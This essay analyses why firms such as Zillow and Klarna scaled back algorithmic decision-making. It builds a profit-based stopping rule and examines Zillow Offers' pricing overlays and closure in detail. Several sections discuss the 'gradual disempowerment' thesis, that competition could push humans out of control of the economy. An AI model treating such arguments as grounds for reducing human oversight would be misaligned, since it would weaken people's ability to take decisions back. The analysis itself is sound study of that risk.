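# Firms that abandoned algorithmic decision-making and what their exits show

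## What it means for a firm to take decisions back from an algorithm

Algorithmic decision-making means letting software choose an action, such as a price, an offer or a reply to a customer, with little or no human judgement in each case. Many firms have adopted it, and some have publicly scaled it back. Zillow, an American property website, announced in November 2021 that it would close its business of buying and reselling homes, which used pricing algorithms. Klarna, a Swedish payments company whose chatbot did the work of hundreds of customer-service agents, began recruiting human agents again in 2025. It is unclear whether such cases show that firms can take decisions back from software when they choose to, or only that they do so when the software earns them less than people would.

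A firm delegates a class of decisions when it hands them to an algorithm. A bank has delegated its lending decisions if a credit score determines whether a loan is approved, but not if a loan officer looks at the score and then decides. Economists treat this as a matter of who holds decision rights. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) model two ways in which powerful AI changes who is best placed to hold those rights. It can codify local knowledge that used to exist only in an employee's head, and it raises the amount of information that a decision-maker can process. Codifying knowledge can also make delegation harder to undo, because an employee whose know-how is now in the software is easier to let go, and the firm may then have nobody to hand the decision back to.

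Revocation is taking delegated decisions back, whether people then make them or nobody does. After Zillow closed its home-buying unit, nobody made them because the company stopped buying houses. An exit is an observed case of revocation by a firm, full or partial. A pause falls short of an exit. About two weeks before the closure, Zillow had said it would stop buying homes until the end of 2021 because of a backlog in renovations and other operations, the Associated Press reported. If it had resumed buying in January, the software would have gone back to the same work.

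### What the firm gives up

In the simplest kind of exit, the firm drops the algorithm and people go back to making the same decisions. A bank, for example, might scrap a scoring model and send applications back to its loan officers. Such a case would be the most informative because the rest of the business stays the same, but neither Zillow nor Klarna is an example.

Zillow gave up a whole line of business in which it staked its own money on forecasts of home prices. Zillow (2021) quoted its chief executive, Rich Barton, as saying that "unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated". But Inman (2021) reported that Barton told investors at the same time that the company would keep investing in the Zestimate, its automated tool for estimating what homes are worth.

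Other firms take back only some decisions from the algorithm. Software still handles routine enquiries, while people handle difficult ones and customers who ask for a person. Klarna's promise that a customer can always reach a human is a partial exit of this kind if it moved any enquiries away from the chatbot.

A firm may also drop one supplier's system while it looks for another, in which case it still intends to delegate the decisions to an algorithm. Outsiders can easily mistake this for a change of mind about automation. Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, writes that McDonald's tried an AI system at its drive-throughs for three years "before ending the effort". That phrase could describe a chain that had lost faith in the idea or one that wanted a better vendor.

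Other firms give up only a plan to expand their use of algorithms. Strictly speaking, this is not a revocation, since the firm takes back nothing it had already delegated. But the press counts such cases as reversals, so a classification needs a place for them.

Klarna shows how badly the categories can be confused. Under a headline in which the company "flips", Ivanova quotes a spokesperson saying that it was "very much still AI-first" and would keep leaving vacancies unfilled, except in freelance customer service. The recruits were not meant to replace software either. According to The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025), a Bloomberg report, the pilot had two agents, and the chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, hoped that the scheme would eventually replace Klarna's few thousand outsourced human agents. heise online's *After AI offensive*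 accurately describes this as insourcing instead of outsourcing. Later in 2025 the chatbot was doing the work of 853 full-time agents, up from 700 at the start of the year. Customer Experience Dive wrote only that Klarna had scaled back its plans to replace people, and those plans are the clearest thing it gave up.

Any hiring at Klarna looks like a retreat partly because its CEO, Siemiatkowski, had said in February 2025 that AI could already do every job that humans do. Hiring is also easy to see from outside, whereas few firms publish the share of decisions that their software makes. And a company can recruit and automate in the same year. *Klarna CEO says company will use humans to offer VIP customer service* (Davis, 2025) reports that Siemiatkowski said "Two things can be true at the same time" when he responded to the headlines before a London audience in June 2025.

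Coverage of Ford is similarly loose. The title of Tom's Guide's *Ford replaced hundreds of engineers with AI* suggests that engineers simply left and then came back. SmarterArticles' *Rehired by the Machine That Fired You* (2026) reports instead that Ford hired, promoted or brought back about 350 veteran engineers over three years. Many were former employees, but the engineers Ford promoted had never left.

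### Two readings of the same exits

These cases can be read as evidence that firms keep the power to take decisions back from an algorithm. Zillow's managers closed a unit with more than a billion dollars in quarterly revenue, even though doing so meant cutting about a quarter of the company's workforce. This reading fits Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), who argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI is not like a separate species but a tool, like electricity or the internet, that its owners can stop using. The reasons executives give also lend it some support. Siemiatkowski spoke of the brand and the quality of support, and said that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor", which suggests that managers like him don't simply choose the cheapest system.

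The rival reading is that firms take decisions back from an algorithm when it earns them less than the human alternative would, but would not do so when it earns so much more that giving it up would lose them business to competitors. Exits come disproportionately from systems that disappointed somebody, because a firm has little reason to abandon one that is making it money. Because of this selection effect, ten more closures like Zillow's would add very little to what we know about how firms treat a system that outcompetes the alternatives. Even the comparison with electricity supports this reading, since we can't predict whether a factory will disconnect from the grid from the fact that it is free to.

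Both readings can be true of Zillow, since one concerns what a firm is able to do and the other what it has reason to do. The distinction matters for systems that do better than people, which a firm may be able to drop but have little reason to. Suppose a system earns somewhat more than human staff would, but not so much that the firm couldn't survive without it. A firm that dropped the system knowing this would be giving up profit to have people decide. One well-documented case of this kind would be stronger evidence that firms can in practice take decisions back than a long list of cases in which firms dropped systems that had failed.

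The selection argument also has a weakness. Quality, reputation and legal risk all eventually affect earnings, so a defender of the argument can describe any exit as underperformance. The claim that a firm dropped a system because it underperformed is informative only if someone measured the system's performance separately from the decision to drop it.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) draws on institutional economics to describe lock-in, the process by which a choice becomes hard to reverse. Lock-in often results less from technical superiority than from sunk costs, organisational routines and the need to coordinate with others. If that holds for algorithms, some firms will keep systems that do worse than people, because write-offs, severance, hiring and training would cost too much or because nobody wants to reopen the question. The number of exits would then understate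 how often automation disappoints.

### Why it matters whether firms can go back

Much of the interest in these cases comes from an argument about the effects of competition. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) write that humanity could lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state without AI systems suddenly seizing power. They say that economies serve human wishes partly because they depend on human labour and judgement, so people lose leverage as machines replace both. They think this loss could become effectively irreversible.

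Kulveit and colleagues argue that as AI systems come to make better and faster decisions about investment, supply chains and resource allocation, companies that insist on strict human oversight will fall behind those that cede control, "potentially to the point of becoming uncompetitive". In their account, investors also move capital towards firms that rely on AI, because a firm can copy a working system for the price of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train and cannot be copied. Regulation adds to the pressure, because employing people brings minimum wages, safety rules and social contributions that software mostly escapes. Finally, firms and workers who expect automation stop investing in the skills it will replace, which Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment. This may be the most important step for a firm that later wants to take decisions back,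 because it weakens the human alternative before anyone needs it.

The paper's summary predicts that those who resist the pressure "will eventually be displaced by those who do not". This is a claim about markets more than about managers. Every firm might keep full power to take decisions back from an algorithm, and occasionally use it, while the market steadily removed the firms that did. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes the same argument more briefly, saying that nobody sets out to surrender authority but that keeping human managers "courts immediate economic disadvantage". In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger thezvi asks how you stop competing firms from using AI if it has the better way of doing something.

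Some of this pressure is already visible in an IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives, cited by Ivanova. In it, 64% said that the risk of falling behind drives them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understand the value. They also reported that only one in four AI projects had delivered the promised return. So fear of rivals can push firms into automation that does not pay, which would also lead to many exits later. But the survey doesn't measure whether firms that give up a system lose business as a result, which the argument of Kulveit and colleagues also requires.

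Jedlička objects that scenarios of this type include feedback that reinforces the risk but not feedback that would hinder it, such as organised resistance. A firm that tries automation, dislikes the result and retreats is a small commercial example of the second kind. How reassuring this is depends on why firms retreat. If they do so only because the systems perform poorly, this feedback will weaken as the systems improve, and it would be weakest when Kulveit and colleagues say it is most needed.

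The strongest published reply on firms is *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay that its author labels as rough notes. It separates making decisions from owning things. Even if human labour loses its value, people will by default still own the capital and receive the income from it. Competition does not obviously change that, because an owner can compete well by letting AI systems make as much money as possible without oversight, and still own the proceeds. Market pressure therefore pushes owners to delegate decisions, but not to give up ownership. The essay also argues that delegating to aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably acts in people's interests, could be a very good outcome, and that refusing to do so could be a grave mistake. Because the process would be gradual, people could respond to problems as they appeared, and governments could regulate companies where necessary.

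The reply seems right about ownership, a step that Kulveit and colleagues do not argue in much detail. It gives much less support to anyone who hopes that firms will take decisions back. Its author expects humans to end up doing almost none of the work or decision-making, approves of this if the AI is aligned, and grants that economic power would become concentrated in few hands. If alignment remains unsolved, the author is far more sympathetic to Kulveit and colleagues' worry. The author disputes that permanent delegation would be bad for people, but not that firms would leave a superior system in place. The advice to deal with problems as they arise also assumes that somebody will still be able to reverse a delegation years after the experienced staff have gone.

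Kulveit (2025) argues in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* that giving every person an AI representative loyal only to them would help at the margin, but that states and corporations also pursue their own goals. A shareholder or manager who wants people to make a company's decisions again may therefore have excellent advice and still not get their way.

### What to ask of each case

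If three facts about each case are known, corporate exits from algorithmic decision-making can test the part of a dispute about the economy's long-run future that concerns firms. They cannot settle the dispute as a whole.

Public accounts usually compare the system's performance with something other than that of people doing the same work. In his statement, Barton compared Zillow's forecasts with what the company had anticipated. That comparison doesn't show whether human buyers would have priced the same houses any better in the same months.

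Exits also differ in who caused them. Managers may act on their own judgement, or investors, customers, staff, a regulator or a court may leave them little choice. A company that withdraws a profitable system under a court order shows that courts can make a firm give up automation, but not that the company would have done so on its own.

The last question is whether the firm later returned to automation. A firm that brings people back for eighteen months and then installs a better model has postponed delegating its decisions. On the day it announces the change, nobody can tell it apart from a firm that has given up automation for good.

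## When a profit-seeking firm would revoke automation

A firm that cared only about profit would take decisions back from an algorithm whenever doing so paid more than it cost. Real firms have other motives too, but what a purely profit-seeking firm would do gives a baseline for judging the firms that have abandoned algorithmic decision-making.

### A stopping rule

Let *a* be the yearly profit the firm makes when the algorithm takes a class of decisions, and *h* the yearly profit it would make if people took them. Revocation then changes yearly profit by *h* − *a*. A firm with a discount rate of *r* values a yearly sum *x* that never stops at *x*/*r*, because *x*/(1 + *r*) + *x*/(1 + *r*)² and so on adds up to that amount. Revocation also has a one-off switching cost, *s*, which covers write-offs, severance, and hiring and training people. So the firm revokes when

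(*h* − *a*)/*r* > *s*

Suppose people would earn the firm *h* = $10 million a year, the interest rate is *r* = 0.1, and switching back to people costs *s* = $5 million. If the algorithm earns $8 million a year, switching back gains $2 million a year, which is worth $20 million today. That is more than the switching cost, so the firm revokes automation. If the algorithm earns $9.7 million, the gain is worth only $3 million today, so the firm keeps a system that it knows underperforms. The break-even point is $9.5 million, because the switching cost is equivalent to $0.5 million a year in interest. If the algorithm earns $12 million, the firm keeps it, since switching back would lose $20 million in today's value and cost another $5 million.

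Some firms close the business instead of having people do the work. In that case, *h* is what the firm earns without doing the work, which may be zero. With the same *r* and *s*, the firm would close the business once it expected to lose more than 0.5 a year. A closure therefore suggests that managers expected losses, but not that people would have done the job better.

The rule also assumes that *a* stays the same, but managers may expect the software to improve. Suppose it earns 8 now and they think it will match people after three years. Going back to people would then gain 2 a year for three years, worth 4.97, which is slightly less than the switching cost. If they expected this to take four years, the gain would be worth 6.34 and they would revoke automation. Managers who expect the software to improve soon may therefore tolerate considerable underperformance.

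*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) proves that once an AI system costs less than a person, after allowing for risk, returning to that person is never the cheapest option as long as human costs stay fixed and switching costs are negligible. The firm would go back only if something else changed, for example if people became more skilled, the AI became riskier or a regulator stepped in.

### Outside penalties and rivals

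Let *e* be a yearly penalty, such as fines or lost customers, that the firm incurs only while it uses the algorithm. The firm now revokes automation when (*h* + *e* − *a*)/*r* > *s*. With *a* at 12 and *h* at 10, *e* must exceed 2.5, of which 2 cancels the algorithm's advantage and 0.5 covers the yearly interest on the switching cost.

Now suppose rivals keep the algorithm and cut their prices. A firm that uses people instead has higher costs and can't match those prices without giving up most of its margin, so *h* falls to 4. If the firm can still earn 12 with the algorithm, it revokes automation only if the penalty exceeds 8.5.

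| Profit with algorithm (*a*) | Profit with people (*h*) | Outside penalty (*e*) | Present value of going back, before switching cost | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 | 0 | 20 | Revokes |
| 9.7 | 10 | 0 | 3 | Keeps |
| 12 | 10 | 0 | −20 | Keeps |
| 12 | 10 | 3 | 10 | Revokes |
| 12 | 4 | 3 | −50 | Keeps |
| 12 | 4 | 9 | 10 | Revokes |

When *h* is 10, the firm could manage without the algorithm. When *h* is 4, the algorithm outcompetes people, as Kulveit and colleagues fear in *Gradual Disempowerment*. But the example depends on *a* staying at 12. If the price war also took 6 from the firm's profit with the algorithm, the gap would be 2 again, and a penalty just above 2.5 would be enough to make the firm revoke automation. Competition makes revocation harder only if it reduces the firm's profit with people more than its profit with the algorithm.

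*The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) models one way this could happen, through falling demand instead of falling prices. Service firms in a region all have access to the same AI model. Each can keep a full team of specialists working with it or let it take over much of the team's work. A firm with a full team keeps more of each dollar of sales after AI fees, but owes salaries however little it sells. Staff spend much of their wages locally, whereas AI fees leave the region, so each firm that automates shrinks the market for the others.

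In an invented example, a firm with a team keeps 60 cents of each dollar of sales and pays $30 in salaries, while an automated firm keeps 40 cents and pays $10. With sales of $120, a firm earns $42 with a team and $38 with automation. If the other firms automate and its sales drop to $80, it earns $18 with a team and $22 with automation. Every firm now earns less than when they all had teams, but a firm that rebuilt its team alone would earn even less. Banerjee and Wang find that over some range, expectations decide the outcome, because firms rebuild if they think demand will grow and automate if they think it will shrink.

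*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) has a bleaker model, also based on lost consumer spending, in which automating is each firm's best choice whatever the others do. No voluntary agreement to hold back would last, because every member would gain by breaking it. The paper's remedy is a tax on automation, which in the stopping rule is a value of *e* set by the government. Both papers are theoretical and leave open how far *h* would fall for a real firm.

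### Why firms wait

Managers don't know what the algorithm will earn next year, which gives them a reason to put off the decision. *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (Dixit, 1989) works out when a firm should enter or leave a market if prices move unpredictably and both steps have costs that it can't recover. The solution is a pair of trigger prices. The firm enters only when the price is higher than its variable cost plus the interest on the cost of entry, and leaves only when the price is lower than its variable cost minus the interest on the cost of exit. Between the two triggers, it carries on as before. Economists call this hysteresis, and Dixit found that it was significant even when the sunk costs were small.

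The same reasoning applies to delegation. Suppose the algorithm earns 9 this year and then either 7 or 11 every year after that, with equal probability. The average is 9, so under the simple rule the firm should revoke, because having people decide is worth 95 after the switching cost and keeping the algorithm forever is worth 90. But waiting a year is worth about 101, because the firm can then revoke if the algorithm earns 7 and keep it if it earns 11. Revoking immediately is worth only about 97, even if the firm can reinstall the algorithm later for another 5.

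In *Investment and Hysteresis*, Dixit (1992) observes that firms do stay in business for long periods despite operating losses. If they treat algorithms the same way, most of the systems they abandon will have performed clearly and persistently badly.

The cost of switching back can also grow while a firm waits. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models people who work either with AI or on their own skill and who tend to copy more successful peers. Practice builds their skill, and reliance on AI erodes it. Without erosion, people would adopt AI when it earned more than expert work and drop it when it earned less. With erosion, they adopt it at the same point, but in the main example others copy the few who go back to working without AI only if AI earns less than about 32% of what an expert does. That threshold depends on how fast people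 relearn, not on how fast they forget.

Even a temporary advantage can lead people to keep using AI after the advantage ends. In a simulation, Lambiotte raised the payoff from AI from 60% to 120% of an expert's, then returned it to 60%. If the boost lasted longer than about 16 periods (one period being the average time between a person's decisions), the group tended to stay with AI afterwards. The simulation models individuals who imitate each other, not firms with finance departments, but a firm's *s* could rise for the same reason. If *s* has risen from 5 to 25 by the time managers reconsider, they will keep the algorithm that earns 8, although they would have dropped it when *s* was 5.

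Battu (2026) reaches a similar result in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, where people's ability to explore and adapt can stay low after the AI has gone. In Battu's model, the effect reverses if the AI supports people's exploration instead of replacing it. Firms can also pay to keep staff in practice, a choice that *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) analyses for workers who can change jobs. A firm that pays for widely useful skills may lose them to a competitor when those workers leave.

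### Holding on too long and letting go too soon

In 1976 the psychologist Barry Staw had business students play a manager allocating research money between a company's divisions. Students who had chosen a division themselves, and then learned that it had done badly, gave it more money than students who had inherited the choice. Staw called this escalating commitment. A chief executive who has publicly announced an automation plan is in much the same position, and a successor may find the plan easier to revoke. But the evidence is shakier than the experiment's fame suggests. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, a page that tracks replications of Staw's study, lists one with mixed results and one that failed.

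Escalation is also puzzling because people usually do less of what has gone badly for them. Wong and Kwong (2018) used simulations to study this in *Resolving the Judgment and Decision-Making Paradox Between Adaptive Learning and Escalation of Commitment*. According to a summary by HKUST (2019), Wong's university in Hong Kong, they found that learning itself can come to make people persist. If so, managers could escalate without wanting to hide a mistake.

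The opposite error is to drop a good system after a bad start. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect. People and organisations repeat what has worked, so they stop trying an option that began badly and never find out whether it would have improved. Denrell, in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, explains that people who overrate an option discover their mistake because they keep using it, while those who underrate it stay away and don't. This can happen without algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm after seeing it err.

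Suppose an algorithm would earn a firm 12 in a normal year but earns 8 in its first, while staff are still learning to use it. If the firm takes the 8 as permanent, it will revoke the automation and never see the results that would correct its mistake. Denrell and March find that slower learning protects against this mistake but also makes people more likely to persist with poor options. Switching costs probably have both effects on firms.

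A firm may abandon a system that would have earned it more than people would, because its managers wrongly believe the system has failed. Such an exit is not evidence that they would knowingly give up the extra profit.

### What exits from failing systems can show

With *h* at 10 and *s* at 5, a profit-seeking firm abandons only systems that earn less than 9.5. Systems that earn 12 stay in place and go unreported. This creates the selection effect, and anyone who studies only exits keeps seeing how firms treat bad systems. Denrell describes managers who form wrong beliefs in much the same way, by relying on biased samples of experience.

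Such cases can settle little, as a likelihood ratio shows. This ratio is the probability of an observation if one view is true, divided by its probability if the other view is true. Optimists here are people who think firms would occasionally give up even a system that outcompetes people, and sceptics are people who think firms almost never would. The probabilities below are illustrative.

Suppose optimists put the chance that a firm drops a failing system within a year at 0.40, and sceptics put it at 0.38. An exit then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.05, which should move someone from even odds to 51% in favour of the optimists. Ten such exits would bring that to 63% if they were independent, but ten exits in one industry after one bad year are not. Now suppose optimists give a 0.05 chance that a firm drops a system that outcompetes people, and sceptics give 0.005. One such exit has a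 likelihood ratio of 10 and should move someone from even odds to 91%. It would take about 45 independent exits from failing systems to do the same.

The calculation is different for a list of exits than for a set of systems followed over time. If half of all systems fail and half outcompete people, the same probabilities imply that superior systems account for one exit in nine on the optimists' view and about one in 77 on the sceptics'. A long list with no such cases would then be evidence against the optimists. But if hardly any systems outcompete people yet, both camps would expect to find none, and we would learn very little from the list.

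Exits from failing systems show that some firms can still revoke automation. They also set an upper limit on the switching cost, *s*. If a profit-seeking firm gives up a system that earns 8 when people would earn 10, its *s* must have been below 20. That limit applies only to that firm at that date.

### Firms with room to choose

The fall in *h* from 10 to 4 depends on rivals being able to take the firm's customers. A firm with market power could drop a system that earns 12, earn 10 without it, and stay in business for decades. If any firm knowingly gives up a superior system, it is likely to be one with market power.

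Managers with that kind of freedom seem to use it, though not necessarily to put people back in charge. *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?* examines American laws that made hostile takeovers harder. After the laws passed, operating performance dropped significantly at firms in industries with little competition, where wages, input costs and overheads rose. Firms in competitive industries showed no significant change. *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2003) also studies takeover laws, and finds that the managers they protected paid higher wages, especially to white-collar staff. These managers also closed fewer old plants and opened fewer new ones, so the paper suggests that they prefer a quiet life. A manager with that preference might be slow to replace staff with software, but would also leave the software in place once it was running.

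Rivals with algorithms don't always cut prices, either. Assad, Clark and colleagues studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017 (*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, 2024). In a 2021 draft, they reported that adopting the software raised margins only at stations with competitors, and that in markets with two stations, margins rose only if both adopted it. In such a market, *h* need not collapse. But a station that went back to setting prices by hand might lose the extra margin, so it would still have a reason to keep the software.

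Customers who will pay more for human service raise *h*. If the firm earns 12 a year with the algorithm and 10 with people, these customers would have to add more than 2.5 a year to make it switch. For a firm with sales of 100, that means raising prices by more than 2.5%, assuming no customers leave and costs stay the same. If rivals have pushed *h* down to 4, the price rise would have to exceed 8.5%.

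Customers say they want human service. Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 customers in February and March 2026, and 87% called it essential that companies using generative AI for customer service offer a way to reach a human. Half said that such AI made service easier. A firm can satisfy both groups by keeping some human agents behind the chatbot, and it may not have to take back any decisions from the AI. In a YouGov survey for the insurer Zurich, reported by Customer Experience Dive, consumers said they would pay more for empathetic human service, but their answers did not commit them to paying.

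*Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports three studies with 1,025 participants and real payments. People designed small computer games with an AI coding agent, and an AI designed others without human input. Buyers offered an average of 47 cents to play the AI's games and 37 cents to play the amateurs' games. Professionals from creative industries also did worse than the AI. Telling buyers who had designed a game made no detectable difference to the AI's lead, which was 6.8 cents when they didn't know and 6.0 cents when they did. Before seeing the AI's ideas, amateurs expected its games to fetch 9 cents less than their own, and professionals expected 17 cents less. A firm that asks its staff how well people would do the job may therefore get too high a figure for *h*.

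People may value a human more when asking a bank for help after a bereavement than when playing a game for a minute. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants, who received AI-written replies to emotional situations, labelled as coming from either a human or an AI. They rated the replies as more empathic and supportive when the label named a human. The studies measured ratings rather than payments, but they suggest that a human premium is most likely where customers want care as well as an answer.

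Customers' status may also matter. *Chatbots make even VIPs feel like "just another customer"*, from the Norwegian School of Economics (NHH), describes research in which high-status customers could feel demoted when a chatbot served them. A firm could apply the stopping rule separately to each group of customers, assigning human staff to those who will pay for them and leaving the rest with the software. It would then make a partial exit even if the algorithm earned more than human staff across the whole business.

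## Zillow's home-buying business, 2018 to 2021

Until 2018 Zillow earned most of its money from advertising and from referring buyers and sellers to estate agents. In April of that year it started buying houses itself, first in Las Vegas and Phoenix. The new business, Zillow Offers, made the company an iBuyer, a firm that uses pricing algorithms to make quick offers on homes and then resells the ones it buys. Two American rivals, Opendoor and Offerpad, had started several years earlier. When Barton, one of Zillow's founders, returned as chief executive in February 2019, he set a target of 5,000 homes a month and $20 billion in yearly revenue within five years. Zillow's total revenue in 2018 was $1.3 billion.

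iBuyers have thin margins. Zillow charged sellers a fee, much as an estate agent charges commission, and did not aim to make money on the resale itself. It wanted its average profit or loss per home to stay within 200 basis points, or 2% (a basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point). With so little to earn on each house, the business had to buy a great many of them and price them accurately.

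Much of the public detail about Zillow Offers comes from a lawsuit that shareholders brought after the business closed. Their *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022) draws on Zillow's statements, press reports and the accounts of five unnamed former employees. Its figures for purchases and profits mostly come from Zillow, but its account of what managers did is an allegation by shareholders seeking damages.

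### How Zillow priced a house

An offer began with the Zestimate, which Zillow had published since 2006 and which covered more than 100 million American homes. An owner who liked the figure could ask Zillow for an offer. A pricing expert then adjusted the Zestimate, according to *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc.* (2022), an order by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington in the shareholders' case. Computer models estimated how long the house would take to sell and how its value would change in the meantime before Zillow made its initial offer. If the owner wanted to go on, an inspector listed the repairs needed, and Zillow subtracted their cost to reach a final offer.

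Suppose the Zestimate is $390,000 and the expert raises it to $400,000 because the house has a new kitchen. The models predict that the house will sell in four months and that prices will rise 2% by then, so the initial offer is $408,000. The inspector finds $9,000 of repairs, so the final offer is $399,000. If prices then stay flat, Zillow has spent $408,000, including repairs, on a house that sells for $400,000. Leaving aside the fee and the cost of holding the house, it has lost about 2%, the most it was willing to lose on an average home.

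The expert and the inspector both judged individual houses, so Zillow had delegated only part of the decision to its algorithm. In February 2021 it delegated more by making the Zestimate the initial cash offer in some markets, with no pricing expert involved. By June this applied to about 900,000 homes in 23 markets. That month Zillow also moved the Zestimate to a neural network and said the estimate would react faster to market trends. It expected the update to make about 30% more homes eligible for an automatic initial offer.

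Zillow had some evidence that its prices were good. Its chief analytics officer, Stan Humphries, said in February 2021 that when owners turned Zillow down and sold in the usual way, their homes sold for within 1% of its offer. But this comparison covered only houses Zillow had not bought. Owners who accepted may have known of defects the model had missed, a problem economists call adverse selection. A small average difference can also hide large errors on individual houses if some offers are too high and others too low.

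### Project Ketchup

In early 2021 the software was bidding too low. House prices were rising faster than it predicted, so owners rejected Zillow's offers, and the homes Zillow did buy sold for more than it had planned. Those it sold in the first quarter earned 549 basis points before interest, far above its target of 200. But it bought only 1,856 homes that quarter, and its long-term target was 5,000 a month. Opendoor was pulling ahead. A senior vice-president told colleagues that this was "code red", according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in the complaint.

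The shareholders alleged that Zillow responded with an initiative called Project Ketchup, a pun on "catch up". Managers added "overlays", automatic increases on top of the prices that the algorithms and analysts had produced. From about the end of May to August 2021, these overlays raised offers across all markets by an average of 4% to 8%, or $16,000 to $32,000 on a $400,000 house.

The district court set out this account in December 2022 when it ruled on Zillow's motion to dismiss. At that stage a judge must accept the complaint's factual allegations as true and decide only whether they would amount to a valid claim. The order therefore does not establish that Project Ketchup worked as the shareholders described it.

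Zillow's purchases did rise sharply.

| Quarter of 2021 | Homes bought | Homes sold | Homes held at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,856 | 1,965 | 1,422 |
| Second | 3,805 | 2,086 | 3,142 |
| Third | 9,680 | 3,032 | about 9,800 |

Zillow stopped signing new contracts in October, but in the fourth quarter it bought another 8,594 homes that it had already agreed to buy.

In August 2021, Zillow told investors its record home purchases reflected progress in its pricing models and automation. Shareholders who sued said this was misleading because managers were overruling the models. Zillow replied there was no real difference between such an overlay and any other adjustment to its algorithm. The judge rejected that argument for the time being because it contradicted the complaint.

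Zillow's argument was better than its reception suggests. A former pricing analyst said that he could change other entries in a spreadsheet but not the add-on. He once priced a house at $800,000 and saw the system add $75,000. He believed that the add-ons reflected where Zillow's machine-learning team expected prices to be in 60 to 90 days. He said that when analysts complained that the values were too high, the team insisted that the values were right. Another former employee said that Zillow had left its algorithms unchanged and put the add-ons on top. If the analyst was right, the add-ons also came from a model.

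On either account, somebody set a rule for how much to add, and software applied it to thousands of offers without anyone deciding house by house. The rule overruled the human analysts as well as the Zestimate. Project Ketchup therefore changed the software's instructions and gave the analysts less say, rather than returning decisions to people. This differs from psychological studies of how people override algorithms, which usually ask participants to correct one prediction at a time.

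The allegations never went to trial. The judge let nearly all the claims go ahead in 2022 and allowed the shareholders to sue as a class in August 2024. Law360's timeline of the case, *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al*, lists a trial date of September 2027. In October 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear Zillow's challenge to the class action, and later that month Zillow agreed to pay $212.5 million. Hagens Berman (2026), the investors' law firm, believes this is the largest securities settlement in the history of that federal court. The judge still has to approve it (Bishop, 2026, *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit*). A company may settle because it expects to lose or because a trial would be long and expensive, so we cannot infer from the payment which version of events was right.

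### The closure and what it cost

Stock analysts gave the first public sign of trouble. In early October 2021, RBC Capital Markets concluded from price cuts on Zillow's houses in Phoenix that the company had paid too much for many of them. Later that month, Zillow paused its purchases. It had also paused them when the pandemic began in early 2020, but by that August it was buying again in all 24 of its markets. During the 2021 pause, KeyBanc, another investment bank, found that Zillow was advertising 66% of its houses for less than it had paid. The day after that news, on 2 November, Zillow announced that it would close the business.

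Zillow wrote down the value of its houses by about $304 million because it had bought them in the third quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million, mainly on houses it had yet to buy. Together, these losses come to about $30,000 for each of the roughly 18,000 homes it bought in the second half of the year. It also planned to cut about 25% of its staff.

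Zillow's Homes segment, which consisted almost entirely of Zillow Offers, lost $422 million before tax in the third quarter of 2021. The core segment, which sells advertising and services to estate agents, made $130 million. Without the write-down, Homes would still have lost about $118 million. It had lost about the same amount in the first half of the year, even though house prices were soaring and each home sold at an unusually large profit. That per-home profit leaves out much of the cost of running the business. Zillow Offers therefore needed to sell many more houses to cover its overheads, even when prices were good.

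Zillow expected the wind-down to take several quarters. It tried to sell about 7,000 houses to institutional investors for roughly $2.8 billion, according to a Bloomberg report cited in the complaint. It completed the wind-down in the third quarter of 2022, within a year of the announcement. The Homes segment lost about $881 million before tax in 2021, and the settlement would bring the total to nearly $1.1 billion.

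Zillow would have lost most of that money even if it had stayed in the business, because it already owned the overpriced houses or had signed contracts to buy them. The switching cost includes only what the closure added, such as severance pay and any discount for selling quickly, and was probably much smaller than the headline figures. Houses are also easier to sell than most things a firm builds around an algorithm, because anyone can buy them.

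### What went wrong

Barton blamed forecasting, since the business relied on predicting house prices three to six months ahead. In early 2021 the software had misjudged the market by bidding too low, so Zillow lost purchases but made unexpectedly large profits on the houses it did buy. The losses came later, after managers had allegedly raised offers above what the software recommended.

Homes sold in the first quarter earned about 5.5% before interest. In November, according to the complaint, Barton expected to lose 5% to 7% on the homes Zillow held, a drop of 10.5 to 12.5 percentage points. One former employee recalled that by July the overlays had added an average of 7% to 8% to offers. If so, the overlays could account for roughly half to three-quarters of the drop.

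The same arithmetic suggests that the first overlay was reasonable. It added about 4%, which would have cut profit from 5.5% to 1.5%, well within the range Zillow wanted. Only the later increases would have pushed the average house into a loss. But this estimate relies on one person's memory and assumes that the software's own offers would have stayed as profitable as they were in the spring. They might not have, since Zillow had attributed much of its early profit to surging house prices. If growth slowed more than the models predicted, Barton's explanation accounts for some of the losses that the overlays don't.

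Renovation delays probably cost less. To keep its offers high, Zillow reduced the repair budgets it deducted from them. One former employee said that the average renovation budget fell from between $8,000 and $10,000 to about $4,500, and another said that pay rates for contractors fell by about 20%. Contractors began to refuse the work as the number of houses grew. In one south-eastern market, about 1,000 homes needed renovation by September. Zillow blamed shortages of labour and materials, which were real in 2021, but a firm that pays less than its competitors has more trouble finding contractors during a shortage.

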